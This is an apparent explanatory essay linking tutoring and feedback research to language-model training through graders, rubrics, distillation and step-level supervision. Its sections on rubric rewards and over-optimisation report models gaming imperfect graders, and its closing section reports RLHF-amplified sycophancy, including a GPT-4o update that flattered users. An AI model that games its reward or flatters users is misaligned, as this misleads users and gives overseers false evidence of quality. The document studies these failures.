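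To test whether the critiques were necessary, the researchers trained another story grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest version. In every round, the writer over-optimised against this grader within 200 training steps. Training the writer directly on the expert's scores gave the best results, but the scores were much less useful for training a grader to predict how the expert would score later stories.

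Ye and Benton also tried leaving out the scores. They put the expert's critique in the grader's prompt and had the grader write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique, then fine-tuned the grader to write the rest without seeing the critique, a form of self-distillation. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as when the prompt also included the expert's score, and the same as copying the expert's full text with the same amount of data. So an expert who can explain what is wrong with a story might not need to score it.

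Written feedback helped much less when it was only included in the prompt. To make a rubric, the expert model compared its own grading with the grader's on ten samples and wrote instructions to correct the differences. The first rubric helped with the stories, but later revisions added little. For Haiku, rubrics were no better than the plain grading instructions. Showing the grader the same few examples of expert grading for every task did little to help either model.

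The graders were trained on the expert's opinions and tested against them, so the experiment measured how well a grader could learn Claude's taste, not whether people would enjoy the stories or whether the research plans would work. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data could differ noticeably. They tested the scores-only and critiques-only graders only on stories.

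### Why a grader's agreement with the expert fades

Ye and Benton also worked out roughly when training against an imperfect grader should help. For a small update on one prompt,

change in the expert's score ∝ average of [expert's score × (grader's score − grader's average score)]

Suppose the expert gives four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the grader gives them 80, 60, 70 and 50. The grader's average is 65, so its scores differ from the average by 15, −5, 5 and −15. Multiplying each difference by the expert's score for that story and averaging the results gives (1,050 − 300 + 250 − 600) / 4 = 100. This is positive, so training should improve the stories even though the grader has the middle two in the wrong order.

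However, the calculation holds only for the kind of stories the writer produces now. As training changed the stories, the correlation between the scores-only grader's judgements and the expert's fell. Each new batch of scores restored it, but it dropped sharply again after a few hundred steps. The correlation fell much less for the grader trained on full critiques. This is what one would expect if the scores-only grader had learned which of the current stories the expert liked, while the grader trained on critiques had learned some of the reasons.

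The formula was also too optimistic, usually predicting an improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. This may be because a story can suddenly get much worse, for instance by becoming incoherent or far too long, and a formula for small steps doesn't capture this.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

The scores-only grader also produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first. Writing the assessment could have made them more robust even if they hadn't learned from the expert's reasons. Two studies by Alibaba researchers separate the two effects. In both, every grader writes reasons before choosing the better of two answers. RL rewards some graders only for the right choice, and others also for giving the reasons that human annotators gave.

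*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 30% of leading graders' correct choices came with flawed reasons. With only two options, a grader can easily choose correctly by guessing. A grader that understands 60% of the pairs and guesses the rest will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct choices will be guesses. RL on the choice alone rewards correct guesses as much as choices based on understanding. When the researchers added a bonus for matching the main points of human critiques, two graders with 7 and 8 billion parameters chose correctly more often.

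*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two OpenAI models. A user asked for short advertisements, with a limit of 100, for something called Tips. Human experts marked one response down because it never mentioned the name and exceeded 100 characters. o3 chose the right response and identified both faults. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice, but it praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

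Their training method gives a grader no reward for a wrong choice. For a right one, the reward depends on how many of the human reasons it lists and how early they appear:

reward for a right choice = (sum, over each matching reason, of the share of reasons so far that match) / (number of human reasons)

Suppose a human gave two reasons. If the grader's first and third reasons match them, the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If its second and third match, the reward falls to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. The reward therefore encourages the grader to start with what mattered most to the human.

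Graders trained this way beat those trained on choices alone by 3 and 7 percentage points on two benchmarks. A model trained against the better grader also improved by 7% in creative writing. These results support the prediction more directly than the story experiment, because people wrote the reasons and both kinds of grader generated explanations for their judgments.

Most preference datasets contain no human critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict how well a grader's reasons would match a human's, and used it on pairs that had only a preference label. The results were comparable to those from having human critiques for all the data. *EnGRICH* (2026) similarly extracts criteria from human critiques and applies them to data with only labels. It reports improvements on seven benchmarks for graders.

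### Can a model exploit written criteria?

Developers can also write the criteria in advance and have a grader check each one. With a rubric-based reward, the score is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. If "gives the hours" has a weight of 1 and "gives the deadline and who must meet it" has a weight of 3, a summary with only the hours scores 1/4.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They used a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models checked the grading but played no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

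With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

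The graders' most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as a summary that gives the deadline but not who must meet it. They also gave credit for things an answer had only implied, or for being on the right topic. Both graders made these mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

Strong judges preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so a longer answer with more claims could satisfy more criteria. Some education researchers similarly worry that students who know the criteria will write to satisfy them and learn little else, but the evidence from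 classrooms is mostly anecdotal.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that rubric-based rewards can produce the same rise and fall in quality as ordinary reward models, and proposed hiding some of the criteria during training. Fresh critiques might also help, because an expert who reads the model's latest answers can point out faults, such as padding, that appeared only after the rubric was written. Ye and Benton's results suggest that the grader then has to be fine-tuned on those critiques, because revising its rubric did little.

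### Letting people edit what a grader has inferred

A person can also correct a grader directly if its conclusions are in words. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) note that two options usually differ in many ways, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. Their system uses a language model to generate reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action for films. Each option is represented by a list of 4,096 numbers, and the system links each dimension to a direction in the space of those lists.

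The researchers tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the system fitted a preference model to that person alone. Limiting the model to the named dimensions, rather than to the same number of random directions, raised its accuracy on choices it hadn't seen by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The participants hadn't given any reasons yet, so the gain came from the language model's general knowledge of what people tend to care about.

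Other participants also saw three of the system's inferences after each choice. Some could keep or remove each inference, and others could change it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The system then looked for preferences that fitted both the choices and the edits.

| Kind of edit | Extra accuracy, dilemmas | Extra accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | 4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
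| Change the level | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

The edits helped most after the first few choices, when the system had little other information. The experiment shows that people can improve a preference model by correcting its reasons, though they can't always tell whether they have succeeded. Participants preferred the edited description of their tastes in all four cases, including the one in which their edits had not made the predictions more accurate. Each model was small and covered only one person's preferences, and nobody trained a language model against it, so the experiment doesn't show whether editing would delay over-optimisation.

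## Does tutoring predict the value of correcting a model step by step?

The critics and graders in these experiments mostly judged finished work, but a tutor can respond to each line as the student writes it. If that is why tutoring works, marking each step of a model's solution should train the model better than scoring only the final answer. The weight this analogy deserves depends on how well tutoring works, and current estimates are far below the most famous one.

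### From two standard deviations to a fifth of one

In a 1984 essay, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigmas", which would take an average student to the 98th percentile. In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), Paul von Hippel traced the claim to the dissertations of two of Bloom's students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils to whole-class teaching, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", which adds tests, corrections and retests to whole-class teaching. After three weeks, the tutored pupils scored about two standard deviations above the whole-class group.

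But the tutored pupils got more than a tutor. Those who scored below 80% on a quiz (90% in Burke's study) got corrections and then a second quiz, which the whole-class group did not. By Burke's account, this added about an hour of teaching a week. The tutors also had special training in giving feedback. The final tests covered only the probability or map-making that the pupils had just studied for the first time, and such narrow tests tend to produce large effects. Pupils in the mastery-learning group had quizzes and corrections but no tutor, and they beat the whole-class group by 1.1 standard deviations. Von Hippel therefore attributes about half of the two sigmas to testing and feedback. In five of the six experiments, each tutor taught three pupils at a time rather than one, according to a review by the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn that the blog Isegoria quotes.

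Broader collections of studies found much smaller effects than Bloom's. Two years before his essay, Cohen, Kulik and Kulik had averaged 65 studies and found an effect of 0.33. The effect was 0.84 on tests the researchers had written themselves and 0.27 on standardised tests. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) found consistently substantial benefits. The 2020 version of that meta-analysis covered 96 studies, none of which reached two sigmas, and found an average effect of 0.37. *Tutoring*, by Loeb and Robinson, puts the averages from meta-analyses between 0.29 and 0.37.

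Even these averages are too high for large programmes. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.42. Among larger American programmes that used standardised tests, the effect was 0.21 for those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. Large programmes had more students per tutor and fewer hours of tutoring, and recent studies suggest that they are often less well run. Small programmes also often select similar students, and the narrower spread of scores raises their effect sizes, which may explain part of the decline.

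Recent trials of tutoring have had mixed results. Barnum (2026), in *High-dosage tutoring was supposed to transform learning. What happened?*, recalls that widely circulated research summaries reported an average student rising to the 65th percentile. An effect of 0.16 standard deviations would raise that student only to the 56th. The University of Chicago Education Lab (2025) assigned 9,000 students to tutoring and 11,000 to a comparison group, and found that tutoring worked on average but that students received far too little of it. According to the Hechinger Report, large programmes in Nashville and Washington, D.C., produced tiny benefits or none. Pedro (2026), in *About tutoring*, describes a large online programme with no positive effects.

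A Danish trial did much better. In *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few*, Bingley, Dietrichson and colleagues (2026) randomised 81 schools in a trial of staff tutoring a few kindergartners each. The targeted children improved by 0.38 standard deviations in decoding words, and untutored classmates gained at least 0.19. Trials that compare tutored children with their classmates would underestimate the effect of tutoring because the classmates benefit too.

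Much of the shortfall in large programmes comes from students who miss sessions or ignore the help they're offered. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as with the same practice software without AI. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. A model in training can't skip a session, so these results don't imply that step-by-step correction would do little for it. Comparisons between kinds of tutoring are a better guide to how much such correction would help.

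### Answers, steps and substeps

VanLehn made those comparisons in a 2011 review, which he summarised in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems). He sorted tutoring by how much reasoning a student does between the tutor's responses. The pupil who has to add 1/2 and 1/3 can again serve as an example.

- With answer-based tutoring, the pupil works on paper, enters 2/5 and learns that it is wrong.
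- With step-based tutoring, the pupil enters each line, and the program can object as soon as one is wrong.
- With substep-based tutoring, the program also discusses the reasoning behind a line, for example by asking why the two fractions need the same denominator.
- A human tutor can step in at any point.

There is good reason to expect feedback on smaller steps to work better. A student who learns that the answer to a long calculation is wrong has to search the whole calculation for the mistake, but has little to search if the tutor objects after one step. A hint is also more likely to be enough when the student needs only one or two inferences to reach the next step.

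These are the average effects VanLehn found, with the number of effects in brackets:

| Kind of tutoring | Compared with no tutoring | With answer-based | With step-based | With substep-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 0.31 (165) | | | |
| Step-based | 0.76 (28) | 0.40 (2) | | |
| Substep-based | 0.40 (26) | 0.32 (6) | 0.16 (11) | |
| Human | 0.79 (10) | −0.04 (1) | 0.21 (10) | −0.12 (5) |

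VanLehn concluded that tutoring works better when students get feedback on each step instead of only on the answer, but that dividing the steps further brings no more improvement. Human tutors did about as well as step-based programs, and none of the 11 comparisons between substep and step feedback showed a significant difference.

The plateau has more direct evidence behind it than the rise, since only two effects compare steps with answers directly. The studies in the first column evidently differ in more than the kind of tutoring, because subtracting their averages puts substeps 0.36 below steps, while the direct comparisons put them 0.16 above. The same subtraction gives steps a lead of 0.45 over answers, which may also partly reflect those other differences.

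Some of the experiments behind the plateau were carefully controlled. In the Why2 studies, students wrote explanations in answer to physics questions. When a step of the explanation was missing or wrong, one group discussed it with a human tutor, others discussed it with one of two computer programs, and another group read a text with the same content as one program's dialogue. Over seven experiments, these groups generally learned equally well, and more than students who only read a textbook. The exception was when beginners used material meant for students who had already taken physics. Those with human tutors then learned more than those who read the text, presumably because the tutors could adapt the material. In another series, VanLehn's group replaced a physics program's short written lessons with dialogues. The three studies that controlled the content properly found no advantage for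 dialogue, but they had only 12 to 26 students each and could easily have missed a modest one.

**If models learn like these students, feedback on each step of their own attempts should teach them more than feedback on the final answer, and still finer feedback should add little.** The comparison is inexact in two ways. Step-based tutors gave hints as well as marks, so a model that gets only a mark on each step receives less help than those students did. VanLehn's substeps were extra conversation about the reasoning, whereas finer feedback for a model usually means marking smaller pieces of text.

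Xu and colleagues' mathematics example shows the same pattern. Feedback that located the first error made the problem far easier to learn than feedback that only judged the whole solution, and correcting that error helped much less.

### The case for correcting the learner's own work

A tutor works on mistakes the student has made, and demonstrations can't do this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2010 why this matters for programs that learn by imitation. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of an expert who always stays in the middle of the road. If it drifts towards the edge, no recording covers its situation, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further.

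If a learner can't recover from a mistake, its errors grow quickly with the length of the task. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar situations, and that after its first mistake every later step is wrong too. On average, it will get about 0.5 steps wrong in a task of 10 steps and 37 wrong in a task of 100. A learner that recovered after each mistake would average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one. In general, errors can grow with the square of the number of steps if the learner can't recover, but only in proportion to the number of steps if it can.

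Their remedy was an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, including situations an expert would never have got into. The program adds these labels to the training data, trains the learner again and repeats the process. The guarantee requires mistakes to be recoverable, because knowing the right action doesn't help if no action can undo the mistake, as when a car has gone over a cliff.

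Language models have the same problem because each token they generate depends on the ones before it. A model trained only on a stronger model's solutions has no training examples of how to continue after its own mistakes.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model calculates how probable it would have found each token at that point. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes, the score for a token is

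score = log p_teacher(token | text so far) − log p_student(token | text so far)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is log(0.05 / 0.5) = −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. When both models give the token the same probability, the score is zero. The self-distillation methods that learn from critiques use a similar formula, but their teacher is the student model itself with feedback in its prompt.

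In one example, the student, a small Qwen3 model, treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misguided phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the reasoning before it.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this method, on-policy distillation, on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already trained on 400,000 of another model's solutions and scored 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. The researchers estimated that reaching 70% with more demonstrations instead would take 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much including the computation used to generate the demonstrations. They extrapolated this from the trend over the first 400,000 demonstrations and did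 not train on the roughly two million it would require.

Qwen's developers had already compared on-policy distillation with RL without extrapolating. Starting from a model that scored 55.0%, RL reached 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% using 1,800 hours. The distilled model also had a stronger model to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detailed feedback.

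Thinking Machines Lab removed that advantage in another experiment by training a model with RL, then using it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The teacher therefore differed from the student only in its RL training. RL had taken 70 updates to reach its final level. The student reached that level in fewer than 10, with 50 to 100 times less computation overall, partly because it could learn from shorter attempts and smaller batches.

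This is strong evidence that detailed feedback speeds up learning, but it doesn't count the work of finding out what to teach. RL had already found a good strategy, and the student only had to copy it. The comparison with tutoring is fair, because human tutors also know how to solve the problem beforehand. But a developer without such a teacher would still have to search for a good strategy first.

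By 2026, many developers had adopted distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that they all give much the same reason: a teacher can respond to every token, while RL gives one number per attempt. However, a summary of one paper, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), describes the token scores as surprisingly brittle when answers are long. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that in self-distillation, a large gap between teacher and student may reflect only a difference in style. Similarly, a tutor who objected to every unusual turn of phrase would give a pupil plenty of feedback, but much of it would have nothing to do with the mathematics. Checking the final answer provides much less information, but that information is about the task.

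### Marking the steps of a solution

Process supervision is closer than outcome supervision to what a step-based tutor does, because a person or a model marks each step of a solution as right or wrong, not only the final answer. In both of the early studies, people marked the steps.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school mathematics problems to compare feedback on final answers (outcome supervision) with feedback on each step (process supervision). Outcome supervision produced about as many correct final answers with less labelling, but process supervision improved the reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with a faulty step fell from 14.0% for the best earlier system to 3.4% for the best methods in the study. Reward models trained only on final answers also learned to judge steps to some extent.

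In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human marks on individual steps. They trained one grader on the steps and another on final answers, then had each choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The step grader chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the final-answer grader did so for 72.4%. This shows that marks on steps make a better grader, but the study didn't test whether they make a better problem-solver, because the researchers didn't train the model that wrote the solutions against either grader.

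Later work on training problem-solvers gives mixed evidence on whether step-by-step feedback is needed. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), Cui and colleagues derived a reward for every token from a grader that had learned only from final answers. Adding these rewards to RL made training about 2.5 times as fast and raised the final reward by 6.9%. In the same year, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only automatic checks of final answers and format, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek's researchers had tried process supervision and given it up. They found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and they warned that a model will learn to exploit a grader that judges steps badly.

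A theoretical result from 2025 helps to explain why final answers can be enough. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that learning from outcomes need not be fundamentally harder than learning from marked steps. If the training data cover good solutions well enough, learning from outcomes needs more data by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

This does not necessarily contradict the exponential gap that Xu and colleagues found, because their learner starts with no idea which option is right at each step. On a problem with ten steps and two options at each, it would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. A pretrained model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in 35% of attempts, so it could learn plenty from scores on final answers. With 50 such steps, its success rate would fall to 0.5%, and feedback on each step would again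 be valuable. The advantage of step feedback should therefore depend on how rarely the model succeeds, which depends on both the model's skill and the problem's length. VanLehn's averages do not test this, because they combine exercises of many lengths.

### Detail, timing and adaptation

Tutoring combines at least three features that can occur separately: the feedback is detailed, it comes while the student is still working, and it is adapted to the student. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) describes a firefighting simulation that saves all its feedback for a debriefing, where the tutor replays and discusses each step. That feedback is as detailed as it would be if the tutor interrupted the student, but it comes later.

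The experiments with models isolate detail best. Three of the training methods differ in two respects:

| Method | Who writes the text | What the feedback covers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's solutions | Teacher | Every token |
| RL on final answers | Student | The whole answer |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token |

The last two rows differ in how detailed the feedback is, but in both the student works on its own attempts. The experiment with an RL-trained teacher is useful because it compares these two rows and so isolates the effect of detail. Hübotter and colleagues also isolated detail by giving all tokens one average weight, and the model learned less. None of these experiments tests VanLehn's plateau, which would require comparing marks on answers, steps and tokens from the same teacher, with everything else equal.

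Researchers have studied timing much less. In these experiments, the model's parameters change only after it has written the text, so the feedback resembles the debriefing more than an interruption. On-policy distillation can score an unfinished answer, but Thinking Machines Lab used this to save computation and didn't compare early with late feedback. In classrooms, timing may matter because it affects how much attention students pay, a reason that doesn't apply to models. VanLehn compared a physics tutor that asked conceptual questions between steps with one that left reflection until the end. Students whose tutor asked between steps did better on conceptual problems (d = 0.50) but no better on quantitative ones. He thinks they paid more attention to questions that came in the middle of a problem.

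Adaptation includes choosing both the feedback and what to work on next. Comparing the first and last rows of the table tests a basic form of adaptation, giving feedback on the student's own work rather than someone else's. The saving of 9 to 30 times suggests that this matters a great deal for models, though this is the figure that relies on extrapolation.

Human tutors adapt to individual students only in limited ways. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reports that they are good at noticing errors but rarely find out which misconception caused them. Telling tutors about a student's misconceptions usually didn't improve their teaching, but telling them which correct ideas the student lacked did. Tutors who worked with the same student for a long time were no more effective than tutors who rotated among students. Most tutors follow a fixed sequence of problems and adjust only the pace,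 moving on after two or three correct answers.

VanLehn wrote partly to advise people who build robots and software agents that humans will teach. He expects human teachers to point out nearly every error, though sometimes too politely for a machine to detect the correction. He also expects them to be poor at working out what caused the errors. If he is right, people are better at marking the steps of a model's solution than at diagnosing why the model went wrong.

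The experiments with models have barely tested how much the choice of the next problem matters. RL partly adjusts the pace on its own, because problems the model always or never solves produce no update. The choice may matter less when feedback is detailed. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student model on 5,120 attempts at a single randomly chosen mathematics problem, with the teacher scoring every token, and the student came close to the teacher's level on AIME.

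## Why does feedback sometimes fail or do harm?

Large tutoring programmes fell short partly because students missed sessions or ignored the help. Feedback can also leave students worse off than if they had received none. Language models have failures that resemble both problems, but the causes may be different.

### When feedback lowers performance

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), which pooled 607 effects from 131 studies. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative. If the effects followed a bell curve with a third of them below zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the average. Some of that spread is sampling error, because a small study can find a negative effect by chance. Harm may also be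 less common in classrooms than in the full set of studies. Kluger and DeNisi included many kinds of performance outside education, while Wisniewski and colleagues included only studies from educational settings and found that 17% of effects were negative.

Kluger and DeNisi explain the harm by where feedback directs a person's attention. Their theory has three levels, from lowest to highest: how to do the task, motivation to do it, and matters beyond the task, including how people see themselves. Suppose a pupil has written that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. "Turn both fractions into sixths" directs attention to the lowest level, and "everyone else got this right" directs it to the highest. Attention is limited, so a pupil who is thinking about being the worst in the class has less left for fractions. The theory therefore predicts that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task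 towards the self.

The figures that Hattie and Timperley took from this meta-analysis fit the theory. Feedback that posed little threat to self-esteem had an average effect of 0.47, compared with 0.08 for feedback that posed a large threat. Butler's finding that pupils made little use of advice when a grade came with it also fits. However, this evidence is indirect, because it uses the kind of feedback as a proxy for where people's attention went. Kluger and DeNisi also found that the results depended on characteristics of the task, which they considered poorly understood.

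Praise can also turn attention to the self, though it is pleasant and poses no obvious threat. In the same figures, feedback with praise had an average effect of 0.09, and feedback without it 0.34. *Teacher Feedback Practices, Student Feedback Motivation, and Feedback Behavior* (Gan, An and Liu, 2021) reviews research on why teachers' praise often disappoints. General or indiscriminate praise is unlikely to help, though teachers tend to believe that praise motivates pupils, and it is probably the most common classroom feedback after grades. The psychologist Carol Dweck makes an exception for praise of effort or strategy. For example, "You checked whether the answer was bigger than a half" praises something the pupil can do again.

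### Feedback that students never use

Many comments have no effect because students don't use them. Gan and colleagues describe research by Price and colleagues, who found that students often failed to collect their feedback. Most of those who collected it read it at least once, but some threw it away, and few worked out what it meant for their own goals. In a 2019 study by Gao and colleagues, Chinese students corrected only 25% of the problems that classmates pointed out in their English writing, and they were less likely to correct the difficult ones.

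Gan and colleagues also surveyed 308 students of English at two Chinese universities. At the less prestigious university, students who said they acted on feedback more did better in the exam, and teachers' feedback was indirectly linked to exam results. At the more prestigious one, neither link was significant. The data came from questionnaires, so the positive result could mean that better students make more use of feedback.

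These findings suggest a prediction with two parts. **Feedback should improve a model only if the model takes it up, and it should do harm when it draws the model towards the evaluator and away from the task.**

### Ten attempts with the solution in the critic's hands

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use feedback under conditions that few teachers could match. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a comment explaining the error without giving the answer. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer, all the model's earlier attempts and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter masked the answer if it appeared in the comment. The model then tried again, up to ten times in all. Its parameters never changed, so this tested whether a model can use feedback in its prompt, not whether it learns anything lasting.

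Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten, all five models were still less accurate than they would have been if they had used all the sound feedback. On the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, even the best models fell short by 15 to 25%. The comments still helped, though. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% of the AIME problems with GPT-4.1 mini's comments and about 47% when told only that its answers were wrong. In classrooms, too, comments help more than being told only that an answer is wrong.

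The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify why two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved certain problems. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications on a sample. Depending on the benchmark and the version, o4-mini attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that Claude did not incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Most of the other failures involved faulty feedback. These percentages exclude the problems that Claude did correct.

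Jiang and colleagues then looked for causes of these failures. Confidence didn't explain them, because models were no worse at correcting answers they had given high probability. Familiarity with the subject and the number of steps in the problem didn't explain them either. Different models got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, a model would often return to the same one or two wrong options despite the comments. Having the model write 25 answers and discard any it had already tried helped, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Hübotter and colleagues found that showing a model its original attempt during training similarly led it back to its first approach.

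"Resistance" is a misleading name for some of these failures, because a model may be unable to carry out the correction. One task was to multiply five-digit numbers using the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, and no model got more than 20% right after ten rounds. Similarly, a pupil who understands that both fractions should be in sixths but can't do the multiplication will give a second answer as wrong as that of a classmate who ignored the comment. Jiang and colleagues found no definite cause, and the most capable models they tested date from early 2025. They suggest that newer models may make better use of good feedback, because the Llama 4 models tended to gain more from it than Llama 3.3 did.

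### Feedback applied too widely

A model can also apply a comment too broadly. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied instructions such as not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. When they put the instruction in the prompt, the model also followed it where it didn't apply, for example in messages to other people. They then had a model generate examples of where the instruction did and didn't apply, and fine-tuned on preferences for the first group while keeping the model's answers to the second close to its original ones. This reduced overgeneralisation by 30%, and the model followed the instruction about as well as before where it was relevant.

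Classroom research on uptake mostly concerns students who correct one essay and repeat the mistake in the next. Feedback can also be applied too widely, because a comment on a single answer rarely states its limits. "This leaves out the deadline" is good advice about the landlord's letter, but a model that applied it to every summary might look for deadlines in a short story. A pupil who had read both stories and letters would probably avoid this mistake. A model may also have learned the difference, but a training method that rewards mentioning deadlines will not use that knowledge unless the training data include cases where a deadline would be out of place.

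### Does training need the model's cooperation?

Uptake matters for some training methods and not for others. A student can leave a worked example unread or forget a mark, but training updates change a model's parameters directly. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a demonstration even if the model couldn't have understood it as advice, and RL on scores doesn't require the model to read anything.

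Critiques are different because most methods rely on the model to turn them into changed predictions or revised answers. In the method by Hübotter and colleagues, feedback that doesn't change the model's predictions has no effect on training. Methods that use revisions also depend on the model applying the critique. Even with step-by-step critiques, the Qwen2.5 model in the study by Zhang and colleagues failed to correct 45% of the hardest problems. Learning to use critiques in the prompt also doesn't guarantee an equal improvement without them, since plain RL on whole exchanges improved revisions much more than first attempts.

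The first part of the prediction therefore holds for critiques, but for a different reason than in classrooms. A critique fails when the model can't use it or when the training method doesn't carry the improvement over to later answers, and neither depends on whether the model is willing.

### Learning to agree

The second part of the prediction concerns harm, and sycophancy is the obvious example. A sycophantic model endorses a user's beliefs even when they are false. Human judgements are one source of this behaviour. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Checking whether raters agree, the usual test of quality, may miss such a bias because raters who work under the same conditions can share it. When they do, collecting more labels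 doesn't average it out.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. They start from the formula for the ideal balance between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. Suppose a user's message contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with it. Then

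increase in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

M_agree is the average of exp(reward / β) over answers that agree with the user, M_correct is the average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases whenever M_agree is larger than M_correct.

Suppose a user insists that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The original model agrees in 20% of its answers, and agreeing earns 0.2 more reward than correcting the user. With β = 0.1, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 65%. If the original model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the share would still be below 1% after training. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that gives the correct answer with high probability, whatever the user says, is therefore largely safe from this effect.

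Average reward can fail to predict the effect of strong optimisation. Suppose every correcting answer earns 1.0, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0.9 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, earns 1.5. Agreeing answers earn less on average (0.96), so weak optimisation (β = 1) slightly reduces agreement from its initial 20%. Strong optimisation (β = 0.1) favours the few charming answers so heavily that agreement rises to 79%. This is a form of over-optimisation, and a developer who checked the model only early in training would miss it. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

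A widely used product went wrong in a similar way in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's fuller explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. OpenAI made this diagnosis after the event, without an experiment to isolate the effect of the ratings.

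A thumbs-up is a kind of praise, so on this account praise affected GPT-4o far more than it usually affects students. Praise does little for students because it contains little information about the task. But when developers turn praise into a reward, training can make everything in the praised answer more probable, including any flattery. The classroom finding that praise is weak should therefore not apply to models trained this way.

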